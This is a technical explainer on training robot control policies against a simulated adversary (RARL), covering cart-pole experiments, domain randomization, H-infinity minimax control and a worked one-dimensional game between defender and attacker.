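# Training control agents against an adversary to withstand unknown disturbances

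## Control agents and the disturbances their designers did not model

A control agent is a program that repeatedly reads measurements of a physical system and sends it commands. Examples include autopilots and the software that keeps a walking robot upright. Engineers often write the agent's rules by hand, but in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent learns them by trial and error.

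A control agent usually trains in a simulator, a program that computes how the system would respond to each command, because practice on real machines is slow, expensive and dangerous. But the simulator leaves out some disturbances that the agent later meets in the world, such as a gust, a worn motor, a faulty sensor or sometimes a person who wants it to fail. In their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Moos, Hansel and colleagues define robustness as the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty in the environment, and they warn that standard reinforcement learning does not provide it by itself. Adversary-based training tries to provide it by adding a second learning agent that disturbs the simulated system in whatever way makes the first agent fail, so that the first agent practices on the hard cases.

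### A cart that balances a pole

In the cart-pole problem, a pole is hinged to the top of a motorised cart on a short track, and the cart has to keep moving to stop the pole from falling over. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard simulator of this problem from a software library for reinforcement learning, describes the state at each moment with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step the agent takes an action, a push of fixed size to the left or right, and the simulator computes the next state. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps.

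An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory records the states, actions and rewards at each step of one run. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, so a perfect run here has a return of 500, and a run that drops the pole at step 40 has a return of 40.

How an agent gets from 40 to 500 is easiest to follow on a real machine. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained policies in simulation for a cart-pole in their laboratory. Their agent sets the motor voltage, anywhere between −10 and +10 volts, a hundred times a second. It earns 1 for each step on which the cart is within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. They discount later rewards, which makes the return

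$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.99,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A reward one second away, a hundred steps, counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

For the balancing task they used REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of this kind. The network reads the state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its voltage from that distribution. Because of the draw, the agent tries slightly different voltages in similar states, and some work out better than others. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by

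$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, $G_t$ is the return from that step onward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment makes actions that preceded high returns more likely. The agent receives only the trajectories that the simulator produced from the equations of motion, not the equations themselves.

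Xu and Tran trained the policy in simulation until it balanced the pole for 20 seconds in 95 percent of 5,000 runs, then copied the network onto the real machine. The policy balanced the real pole and recovered when they tapped it up to about 14 degrees off vertical, although the simulation had not included taps.

In the second task, a policy for swinging the pole up from its hanging position succeeded in the simulator but wrecked the laboratory cart in about two seconds. The commanded voltage jumped from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within two hundredths of a second, the wheel slipped as the cart reversed, and the plastic broke. Xu and Tran suspect sensor noise and small errors in the model. When they added moderate noise to the simulated states and commands, they saw the same violent switching. The same equations were accurate enough for balancing but not for swinging up, so how much an omission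 matters depends on what the policy does with the machine.

### Disturbances, natural and human-made

A disturbance is any influence on the system that the agent did not command. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) mentions natural disturbances such as wind gusts, ocean currents, turbulence and slippery surfaces. Other examples are a heavier payload than planned and a bearing that wears out. People can also cause disturbances by mistake, such as by entering a wrong setting or refitting a sensor crookedly, or deliberately, by feeding the agent false readings or sabotaging the motor.

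It can take a long time to tell whether a disturbance is accidental or deliberate. Early in 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with pumping stations. The cause was Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for the contractor that installed the system, who drove around the district with a stolen station computer and a radio and sent the system false messages. The engineers at first found it easier to blame installation errors and reinstalled all the software, as Abrams and Weiss recount in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the unexplained faults went on for nearly two months before the contractor's engineers confirmed human intervention.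 At his trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or staff error could have produced the messages, and he could point to identical ones in the log from other addresses. Engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent those.

There is a mathematical reason for the confusion. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, describe a linear system by

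$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \eta.$$

The state is $x$, the commands are $u$, and $\eta$ stands for all unknown inputs. The matrices $A$ and $B$ determine how the state and the commands drive the motion. A fault of size $f$ contributes $\eta = Ef$, where $E$ describes how the fault enters the system. An attacker who tampers with the commands contributes $\eta = B\alpha$. The measurements show only the combined effect, so if the attacker can pick $\alpha$ such that $B\alpha = Ef$, no measurement can distinguish the attack from the fault. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack. A filter can tell the two apart when they push the state in different directions, and Roy and Dey's filter did so in simulation. They assume that the attacker does not tamper with the sensors and that a fault and an attack never occur at the same time.

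On the cart, a change in motor voltage can exactly reproduce the effect of a change in drag. In Xu and Tran's equations, the two appear only as the motor's push minus the drag, and with their parameter values one volt produces about 1.7 newtons of push. If wear doubled the cart's own damping, an adversary could produce the same motion by secretly subtracting about 3.1 volts from the command for every metre per second of cart speed, as long as the motor could deliver the altered voltage. The policy's inputs, which are position, velocity and angle, would be identical in both cases.

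An agent that only has to keep the pole up does not need to distinguish faults from attacks. Repair crews do, and *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) warns that looking for the two separately may lead to misdiagnosis and missed threats. Designers should also distinguish them, because engineers can generate fault data in advance from devices they know, while attacks are unknown before they happen, as *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) observes about industrial control systems. Attackers can also time a disturbance for when the pole is already leaning, whereas a fault such as a worn bearing is not timed that way.

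### Three meanings of "unknown"

People use "unknown disturbance" for three rather different situations, and a method that copes with one of them can be useless in another.

The mildest disturbance is an unknown value of a known parameter. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a weight that an engineer knows only to within some interval. The pole in the laboratory nominally weighs 0.23 kilograms, but it might really weigh 0.21 or 0.25. Because the weight is a single number that stays constant during a run, a designer can try ten values across the interval and be fairly confident about how the agent will handle the ones in between.

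A disturbance with an unknown pattern is much harder to handle, even when its channel is known. A disturbance channel is the place where a disturbance enters, which may be a force, a command, a sensor reading or a physical parameter. The designer knows that something may push the pole, but not when, in which direction or in what sequence. Sometimes engineers assign probabilities to the patterns, for instance by assuming Gaussian noise. Otherwise they set only a bound on the disturbance's size and design the controller to withstand the worst case within it. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the bound typically comes from human experts or from data. Even a tight bound leaves a huge number of patterns. With three options per step (push left, push right, do nothing), a run of 500 steps has $3^{500}$ possible patterns, a number with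 239 digits.

The pattern of a disturbance over time can matter more than its size. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of agent on a simulated cart-pole without disturbances, then corrupted their observations. An impulse lasting two steps did no significant harm, even at very high values. A sawtooth signal, which repeatedly climbs and drops back throughout the run, soon reduced the returns of all four agents to zero as its size increased. Testing only impulses would have made these policies seem robust to sensor errors.

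The last kind of disturbance comes through a channel that nobody thought of. Xu and Tran's broken wheel is a good candidate. Their model has thirteen physical parameters but no term for a wheel losing its grip, so no setting of those parameters would have made the simulated wheel slip. Maroochy is another candidate, because the system had no defence against a fake pumping station's radio message, sent from a laptop in a car. Some theorists try to handle such cases within reinforcement learning. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that extends its estimates to states it had not known to exist. It does so only after encountering them, so a cart's wheel would already be broken when the agent began to adapt.

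Whether a disturbance counts as an unknown channel or an unknown pattern depends on what the designer has already modeled. Wind is an unknown channel if the simulator varies only masses, but an unknown pattern if it already applies a sideways force to the pole. An unforeseen cause can also act through a channel the designer did model. For example, the designer doesn't need to have foreseen a cat jumping at the pole if the simulator already includes pushes of that strength.

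### Domain randomization and its list

The ordinary remedy is domain randomization: training on simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, without an attacker. At the start of a run the program draws a set of parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from a distribution $p$ that the designer has chosen. The agent completes its run in that version of the world, the learning algorithm updates the policy, and the next run gets a fresh draw. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the aim as

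$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi_\theta; \xi)\,],$$

with $J$ the expected return of the policy in world $\xi$. The policy has to do well on average over the whole collection, which discourages it from relying on the quirks of one simulator.

Varying a simulator's parameters during training often helps an agent handle unknown values of those parameters. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated quadrotor drone that balances a pendulum in flight. One was trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response each varied by up to 10 percent. Over 1,000 runs with randomized parameters, the policy trained with fixed parameters averaged a reward of 440, and the one trained with varied parameters averaged 643. The spread was wide (176 and 232, respectively). The test also varied the dynamics much as the training had, so the gain was measured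 only for parameters the designers had already chosen to vary.

Designers may have to specify many disturbances. For a two-legged robot on wheels that climbs obstacles without a camera, *CTBC* (2025) specifies a payload between −0.5 and 2 kilograms, a friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.6, motor torque within 20 percent of nominal, delays of up to 20 milliseconds, sensor offsets, a shifted centre of mass, and a push every eight seconds. The designers had to think of each disturbance, choose its range and decide how likely each value should be. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that the policy should perform in the real system if the real parameters lie inside the randomized set. But *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use when the distribution puts almost no probability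 near it.

Making every range very wide can hurt performance, because a policy that must be safe across widely different dynamics may become cautious everywhere, including on the machine it was meant for. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of lost precision when a task needs fast, accurate motion. Xu and Tran had a similar problem when they repaired their swing-up policy. They first smoothed the voltage with a filter to protect the hardware. Then they tried three randomization schemes: all physical parameters by up to 10 percent, three motor constants by 5 percent, and those three constants plus the damping at the hinge by 10 percent. Several of the resulting policies swung the pole up reliably in simulation under mild disturbances. In the laboratory, only the one with three randomized constants worked; a policy from the broadest scheme swung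 the pole for 200 seconds without getting it upright. The schemes also differed in their ranges and training schedules, so the trials don't show which change caused the failures, and Xu and Tran themselves call them a limited campaign.

Two gaps remain even with a good list. The objective is an average, so a policy can drop the pole in one simulated world out of a hundred and still score very well. Random draws are also a poor way to find harmful patterns. If a coin flip decides at every step whether to push the pole left or right, the chance that the next twenty pushes, which take a fifth of a second on Xu and Tran's machine, all go left is about one in a million.

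A second agent could deliberately search for disturbances that make the control agent fail. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues call it "infeasible" to list every way in which simulation and reality might differ. They note that many modelling errors behave like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. So they give a second agent, the attacker (their "adversary"), control of such forces in the simulator. They reward it only when the first agent, the defender (their "protagonist"), does badly, which makes the training a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. With this method, called RARL, the designer no longer has to think of each disturbance, such as a gust or a worn bearing, but still has to decide where the attacker can apply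 force and how much.

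## Disturbance as the move of an opponent

The attacker in RARL can only apply forces, but Pinto and colleagues want the defender to cope with wrong masses, worn parts and any other simulator errors. Forces can stand in for these errors because an error in the simulator can be rewritten as an extra force, a technique control engineers used long before RARL.

### A modelling error as an extra push

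Suppose a machine is in state $x$ and receives the command $u$. The simulator computes the next state as $f(x,u)$, but the real machine moves to $F(x,u)$. Call the difference $w$:

$$w = F(x,u) - f(x,u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(x,u) = f(x,u) + w.$$

The second equation holds exactly, however bad the simulator is. Someone who adds the right $w$ to the simulated state at every step will reproduce the real machine. If the simulator assumes that the next state is $x + u$, and in reality it is $1.2x + u$, then the right $w$ is $0.2x$: a push of 0.2 when $x$ is 1, and of 0.4 when $x$ is 2. ("Push" here means anything that adds to the next state.)

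Noise pushes the state outward about as often as inward, but a modelling error such as $w = 0.2x$ always pushes it outward. Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, warn that disturbances due to modelling errors can be strongly correlated, so the usual Gaussian assumption may fail. (The later survey by Moos and colleagues has the same title.) A designer who does not know the error cannot write down $w$, but can still ask for a controller that copes with every $w$ up to some size, since the real machine's $w$ is then among them. Checking the worst $w$ is enough, and that is the one an opponent would pick, so the designer can treat the disturbance as an opponent's move without assuming that it is actually hostile.

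An opponent can reproduce a modelling error only if it can push the state in the same direction and by the same amount. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, write the next state as $Ax + Bu + Cw$, where the matrix $C$ fixes the directions in which the opponent's move $w$ can push the state. They allow $w$ to depend on the state in a nonlinear way, so $Cw$ can also represent the error from treating a nonlinear machine as linear. But no choice of $w$ can reproduce an error that moves the state in a direction $C$ leaves out. An error can also be too large to reproduce. When $x$ is 10, an error of $0.2x$ amounts to a push of 2, which an opponent limited to a push of 1 cannot match.

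### From H-infinity control to RARL

Engineers wanted controllers that would still work when the real machine differed from the model well before they had a good method for designing them. According to Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, two approaches dominated the 1960s and early 1970s. One allowed for small deviations from a nominal model, and the other, linear-quadratic-Gaussian design, modelled disturbances as Gaussian noise. Some researchers already proposed minimising the cost under the worst disturbance instead, and took the name "minimax controller" from the statistical decision theory of the 1950s. But because a controller reacts during a run, their proposal required a theory of games played over time, which was not yet developed enough to yield general methods.

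The noise-based designs turned out to have a serious weakness. As Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recall in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Doyle showed in 1978 that small changes in the dynamics can be enough to upset them. H-infinity control addresses this by measuring how strongly a controlled system amplifies disturbances. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give the measure as

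$$\|T_\pi\|_\infty^2 \;=\; \sup_{w \neq 0} \; \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \|y_t\|^2}{\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \|w_t\|^2}.$$

Here $w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $y_t$ is the output, a list of the quantities the designer wants to keep small, such as the pole's angle and the motor's effort. The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $T_\pi$ is the map from disturbances to outputs when the policy $\pi$ controls the machine, starting from rest. The symbol sup denotes the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, over all nonzero disturbance sequences. Engineers call these sums of squares "energy", though they need not be physical energy. If the bound is 9, the output's energy is at most nine times the disturbance's.

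The game is already hidden in the ratio. Keeping it at or below some number $\gamma^2$ means keeping $\sum \|y_t\|^2 - \gamma^2 \sum \|w_t\|^2$ at or below zero for every $w$, so the designer looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi \max_w \; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left( \|y_t\|^2 - \gamma^2 \|w_t\|^2 \right).$$

The opponent's score is the output energy it causes minus $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy it uses. Başar and Bernhard (1991), in *H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems*, analyzed this as a dynamic game.

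A bound on the ratio is valuable because of the small-gain theorem. A modelling error produces a disturbance $w$ that depends on the machine's own states and commands, so disturbances affect the outputs and the outputs cause new disturbances. If the controlled system amplifies disturbances by at most $\gamma$, and the modelling error amplifies the outputs by less than $1/\gamma$, the signal shrinks on each pass around this loop and the machine stays stable. The theorem holds for any stable error of that size, whatever its form, but applying it requires knowing how large the error can be. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) relies on the theorem for stability under model uncertainty.

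Morimoto and Doya brought the game into reinforcement learning. They train an actor that chooses commands, a disturber that chooses disturbances, and a critic that estimates the value of each state. To the ordinary reward they add $\gamma^2\|w\|^2$ as a bonus for withstanding a disturbance, which is the opponent's payment seen from the other side. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram. Near the upright position the equations are almost linear, so they could compare what the program had learned with the exact H-infinity solution, and the two nearly coincided. (They started that run from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable.)

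No such formula was available for swinging the pendulum up from below. Morimoto and Doya found that a standard agent needed fewer swings than the agent trained against the disturber on the pendulum both had practised on, but only the latter could raise a pendulum with three times the mass and thirty times the friction. A test on one altered pendulum is weak evidence of how far this robustness extends. The journal version, Morimoto and Doya (2005), adds a cart-pole, on which the method also learned a robust swing-up.

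Pinto and colleagues, who credit Başar and Bernhard with the rewriting trick, took up the idea in 2017 with larger networks and simulated walking robots. The objective of RARL is

$$R^{1*} = \max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the defender's policy, $\nu$ the attacker's, $s_t$ the state at step $t$, $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ the two agents' actions, $r$ the defender's reward and $T$ the number of steps in a run. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random starting states and random actions. The attacker's reward is $-r$. Pinto and colleagues take the result to be the same whichever agent commits to a policy first, which requires an equilibrium, and some games have none in single policies.

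RARL differs from the older theory in two important ways. It puts a hard limit on the attacker's force instead of penalizing it, and it searches for the two policies in turn by trial and error, so the attacker it finds may not be the worst one possible. Lee and Lee train their own method on a ratio of cost to disturbance energy, but they claim no H-infinity guarantee because they measure the ratio for one trained attacker, while the H-infinity definition takes the supremum over all disturbances. For the same reason, RARL does not inherit the guarantee of the small-gain theorem.

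### The game in one dimension

With a single number as the state, one can solve the whole game by hand. Let $x$ be the distance of a cart from its mark, and let

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

The defender chooses the control $u$ and the attacker chooses the disturbance $w$. Each step adds $x^2 + u^2 - g^2 w^2$ to a total that the defender tries to minimize and the attacker tries to maximize. The first two terms penalize the defender for distance from zero and for control effort. The last term penalizes the attacker for disturbance, and its weight $g^2$ is the $\gamma^2$ of the H-infinity game.

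Suppose that from state $x$, with both playing as well as they can, the total still to come is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Once the defender has chosen $u$, the attacker picks $w$ to maximise

$$-g^2w^2 + P(x+u+w)^2.$$

If $g^2$ is larger than $P$, this expression has a peak at $w = P(x+u)/(g^2 - P)$. Its height there is $M(x+u)^2$, with $M = g^2P/(g^2-P)$. The defender therefore minimises $u^2 + M(x+u)^2$, and the best choice is

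$$u = -kx, \qquad k = \frac{M}{1+M}.$$

The number $k$ is the gain, the share of the distance that the defender tries to remove in one step. Substituting this $u$ leaves a total of $x^2 + kx^2$, so $P = 1 + k$. Eliminating $P$ and $M$ gives

$$k^2 + k = \frac{g^2}{g^2-1}.$$

Having no attacker is equivalent to making $g^2$ infinite. The right-hand side is then 1, and $k = 0.618$. At $g^2 = 4$ the right-hand side is 4/3, and $k = 0.758$. As $g^2$ falls towards 2, the right-hand side rises to 2 and $k$ tends to 1. Lee and colleagues derive a matrix formula for linear systems of any dimension, which gives the same gains when every matrix in it equals 1.

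At $g^2 = 4$ the attacker's best reply is $w = 0.19x$, a mild outward push proportional to the distance. The defender faces the same dynamics as if the cart's true coefficient were 1.19 instead of 1, so the attacker has in effect chosen a modelling error. Starting from $x = 1$, the push raises the defender's cost for distance and effort from 1.673 to 1.935. Subtracting the attacker's penalty of 0.177 leaves a total of 1.758. Neither player can improve its result by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a saddle point, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

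Below $g^2 = 2$, the attacker can make the total as large as it likes. Its expression has a peak only while $g^2$ exceeds $P = 1 + k$, and at $g^2 = 2$ the two are equal. When $k = 1$, for example, the defender cancels the entire distance at every step, so the next state is the attacker's last push $w$. That push adds $w^2$ to the total for distance and another $w^2$ for the effort of cancelling it. If the attacker's penalty is only $1.9w^2$, each push raises the total by $0.1w^2$, and harder pushes raise it without limit. With a smaller gain $k$, the defender loses even more to a steady push, and with a larger one it loses more to a push that keeps changing sign.

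Lee and colleagues prove that no controller, even one that remembers past pushes, can have a finite worst-case total unless the solution $P$ stays below the penalty weight on the disturbance. For the cart, the threshold on $g$ is $\sqrt{2}$. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses $\gamma^*$ for the corresponding threshold in continuous time, below which no stabilising saddle point exists.

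### What the attacker changes in the defender

The three gains compare as follows.

| | No attacker | $g^2 = 4$ | $g^2 \to 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $k$ | 0.618 | 0.758 | 1 |
| Distance from the mark under a constant push of 1 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy | 3.62 | 2.74 | 2.00 |
| Undisturbed cost from $x = 1$ | 1.62 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| True coefficients $a$ for which the cart is stable | −0.38 to 1.62 | −0.24 to 1.76 | 0 to 2 |

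Under a constant push of 1, the cart comes to rest where the defender's command cancels the push. There $kx = 1$, so the offset is $1/k$, and no gain in the table brings the cart back to its mark. The offset is about 38 percent smaller for the defender trained with the lowest penalty on the attacker's pushes than for the one trained without an attacker.

A steady push is also the most damaging pattern for these gains. Once the system settles, the defender's penalty at each step is $1/k^2$ for distance plus 1 for effort, against a disturbance energy of 1, so the H-infinity ratio is $1 + 1/k^2$. At $g^2 = 4$ this ratio is 2.74, below the game's guaranteed upper bound of 4.

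This protection worsens performance when there is no disturbance. The defender trained at $g^2 = 4$ then does about 3 percent worse than the best possible, and at the limit of 2 it does 24 percent worse. The bounds on this gap that Lee and colleagues prove for linear systems shrink with the fourth power of $\gamma$, so a designer can gain a little robustness while losing very little performance. On the cart, raising $g^2$ from 4 to 8 cuts the gap from 0.055 to 0.011.

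The last row of the table is less favourable to adversarial training. Suppose the true dynamics are $ax + u$, but the defender still plays $u = -kx$ with $k$ learned for $a = 1$. The next state is $(a-k)x$, which shrinks only if $a$ lies between $k-1$ and $k+1$. That interval is two units wide for every $k$. Training against the attacker raises $k$ to 1, which centres the interval on the assumed value of $a$ but does not widen it. A cart with $a = -0.3$ is unstable under $k = 1$, although it is stable under the gain learned without an attacker.

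The distance from 1 to the nearer edge does grow, and it equals $k$. Without an attacker, the true coefficient can be up to 1.38 below the assumed one but only 0.62 above it, whereas at $k = 1$ it can be off by up to 1 in either direction. The small-gain theorem gives exactly the distance to the nearer edge, because it assumes nothing about the direction of the error. A designer who doesn't know which way the simulator is wrong should prefer the centred interval, but one who knows that the real coefficient is lower than assumed would do better without the attacker, at least for stability. These limits apply only to a wrong coefficient; other kinds of error, such as a delayed command, have their own.

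### The force limit as a degree of pessimism

In RARL the designer sets no price, only a maximum force, and Pinto and colleagues explain what it is for by comparing it with a quantity from finance. They expect many policies trained for the average return, as in domain randomization, to fail when conditions change, so they prefer conditional value at risk:

$$\rho_{RC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\,\right].$$

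Here $\rho$ is the policy's expected return in one version of the simulator, and $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the returns across versions fall. With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, $\rho_{RC}$ is the average return over the worst tenth of the simulators. A more pessimistic designer would choose a smaller $\alpha$. At 100 percent, $\rho_{RC}$ is the ordinary average.

An earlier method called EPOpt estimates this directly by varying masses and friction and training on the worst runs. RARL lets the attacker produce the bad runs instead, and the attacker's strength takes the place of $\alpha$. Pinto and colleagues write, "As the adversary becomes stronger, RARL optimizes for lower percentiles." They note that an attacker with no force gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while one with far too much can always prevent the defender from doing the task. Training becomes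 unstable well before that point. The designer picks a strength between these extremes, depending on how harsh the conditions are that the defender should prepare for.

This seems to describe the force limit's effect correctly, but the link to percentiles is an analogy that Pinto and colleagues do not prove. A percentile requires a probability distribution, and nothing specifies one for the attacker's pushes. Two designers who disagree about how common heavy poles are would assign different percentiles to the same run, even with the same attacker and force limit. The attacker may also produce runs worse than any simulator in the collection would, and these have no corresponding percentile. Or it may learn badly and never produce a run in the worst tenth.

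For linear systems, exact results connect the game to measures of pessimism that don't use percentiles. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) constructs a game in which the attacker is penalised for disturbances, and its solution is the same controller as in risk-sensitive control. In risk-sensitive control, the designer minimises the average of an exponential of the cost, so high-cost runs count far more than low-cost ones. A smaller penalty on the attacker thus corresponds to a stronger aversion to high-cost runs. Zhang and colleagues trace the connection between risk-sensitive control and zero-sum games to Jacobson's 1973 work.

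Lee and colleagues' formulation is closer to RARL because it limits the attacker's average energy instead of penalizing it. They add random noise to the system and show that for any limit, there is a penalty that leads to the same controller. On the cart, with noise of variance 1, a penalty of 4 corresponds to an attacker whose squared push averages about 0.76, somewhat less than the noise variance. Raising the limit moves the gain towards 1 and lowering it moves the gain back towards 0.618, so the limit adjusts how pessimistic the controller is.

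If there is no noise and the cart starts at its mark, doubling the limit on the push doubles every distance and every command. This multiplies all costs by four and leaves the ranking of the gains unchanged, so the best gain is 1 for any limit. The effect of a 5-newton force limit on the choice of gain therefore depends on how the limit compares with the other disturbances in the simulator and with how far from its target the machine starts.

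RARL also limits each push separately, which changes how the attacker behaves. On the cart, the attacker that is penalised for pushing plays $0.19x$, so it almost stops pushing once the cart is near its mark. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) derive the worst disturbance for a class of nonlinear machines and find that an attacker with a limit on each push always pushes at full strength and changes only the direction. A defender trained against it has no calm periods to practise fine corrections. They also warn that a policy becomes too conservative when trained against one attacker with a very large set of permitted disturbances, and doesn't learn the task at all when the attacker has no limit.

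## How attacker and defender collect trajectories and learn in turn

A few lines of algebra are enough to solve the one-dimensional cart game, but not the game for a walking robot. Pinto and colleagues considered computing the equilibrium at every iteration of training but rejected the idea because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL instead runs the two policies against each other in the simulator and improves them in turn.

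### One round of RARL

The defender's policy $\mu$ has the weights $\theta^\mu$, and the attacker's policy $\nu$ has the weights $\theta^\nu$. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Set both $\theta^\mu$ and $\theta^\nu$ at random.
2. Run both policies together in the simulator to collect $N_{\text{traj}}$ trajectories.
3. Take the states, the defender's actions and the defender's rewards from these trajectories, and use them to update $\theta^\mu$. Leave $\theta^\nu$ alone.
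4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the defender has had $N_\mu$ updates.
5. Collect new trajectories with the improved defender. Take the states, the attacker's actions and the attacker's rewards, and use them to update $\theta^\nu$. Leave $\theta^\mu$ alone. Repeat, with new trajectories each time, until the attacker has had $N_\nu$ updates.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after $N_{\text{iter}}$ rounds.

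Pinto and colleagues computed the updates with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They trained for 100 rounds on the cart-pole and for 500 on simulated robots that swim, hop, run and walk.

A single recorded step on the cart-pole might look like this. The cart is 0.10 metres right of centre and moving right at 0.30 metres per second. The pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is falling further at 0.20 radians per second. The defender pushes the cart to the right with 6 newtons, and the attacker pushes the pole to the right with 1 newton. The pole stays up for this step, so the defender earns 1 and the attacker earns −1:

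$$(s_t,\, a^1_t,\, a^2_t,\, r^1_t,\, r^2_t) = \big((0.10,\ 0.30,\ 0.05,\ 0.20),\ 6,\ 1,\ +1,\ -1\big).$$

The program splits this record into two training examples:

| | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the defender | (0.10, 0.30, 0.05, 0.20) | 6 | +1 |
| For the attacker | (0.10, 0.30, 0.05, 0.20) | 1 | −1 |

RARL uses only the example from the agent whose turn it is to learn. The defender's example doesn't include the attacker's push, which shows up only in the states and rewards that follow, as a gust of wind would. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore treat the attacker as part of the simulator and needs no changes.

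The same algorithm works for the attacker, although all its returns are negative. Under REINFORCE, a push followed by another 200 steps of balancing has a return of −200, and a push followed by a fall 20 steps later has a return of −20. An update on either push makes that push less likely, but the reduction is far larger for the first. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the push that led to the fall becomes more likely on average.

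### Fresh trajectories and a frozen opponent

REINFORCE assumes that the policy it is updating chose the actions in the data. Suppose the policy pushes left half the time, so a batch of 100 pushes contains about 50 in each direction. An update then raises the probability of pushing left to 0.8. The new policy would push right only about 20 times in 100, so a second update from the same batch would give pushes to the right too much weight.

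A program can correct for this by weighting each action by its new probability divided by its old one. In the example, pushes to the left get a weight of 1.6 and pushes to the right a weight of 0.4, which restores the proportions of 80 and 20. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) applies RARL to a simulated small aircraft using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that relies on this ratio. Here PPO makes ten passes over each batch before it needs a new one. Once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the score that PPO maximizes.

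The ratio corrects only for changes in the learner's own policy. If the attacker has learned since the program collected the batch, the trajectories show how the defender's actions turned out against the attacker's old policy. The program cannot reweight the defender's examples for this change because they don't record the attacker's pushes.

Freezing the opponent avoids a similar problem within a phase. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that a defender training against a fixed RARL attacker faces an ordinary one-agent problem. The same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. If both agents changed at once, an action could go from good to bad during a phase for reasons that the defender's data would not show.

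The freeze has to be temporary, because a defender can overfit to an attacker that never changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes alternation as a practical approximation, in contrast to methods that seek formal guarantees from the game's equilibrium.

### What a round costs

Suppose each batch has 20 trajectories of 500 steps, and each agent gets five updates per round. The defender's and attacker's phases then take 20 × 500 × 5 = 50,000 simulated steps each, so 500 rounds take 50 million steps. On Xu and Tran's machine, which makes 100 steps a second, that would be almost six days of continuous balancing. Training the defender alone, still with five updates per round, would take half as long.

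These are upper limits, because runs end early when the pole falls. If the attacker learns to end every run after 40 steps, a batch of 20 trajectories shrinks from 10,000 steps to 800, and the defender gets the least data when it is doing worst. A designer can avoid this by fixing the number of steps in a batch instead of the number of trajectories. Marquis and colleagues do this by running eight simulators in parallel for 2,048 steps each, for a total of 16,384 steps per update.

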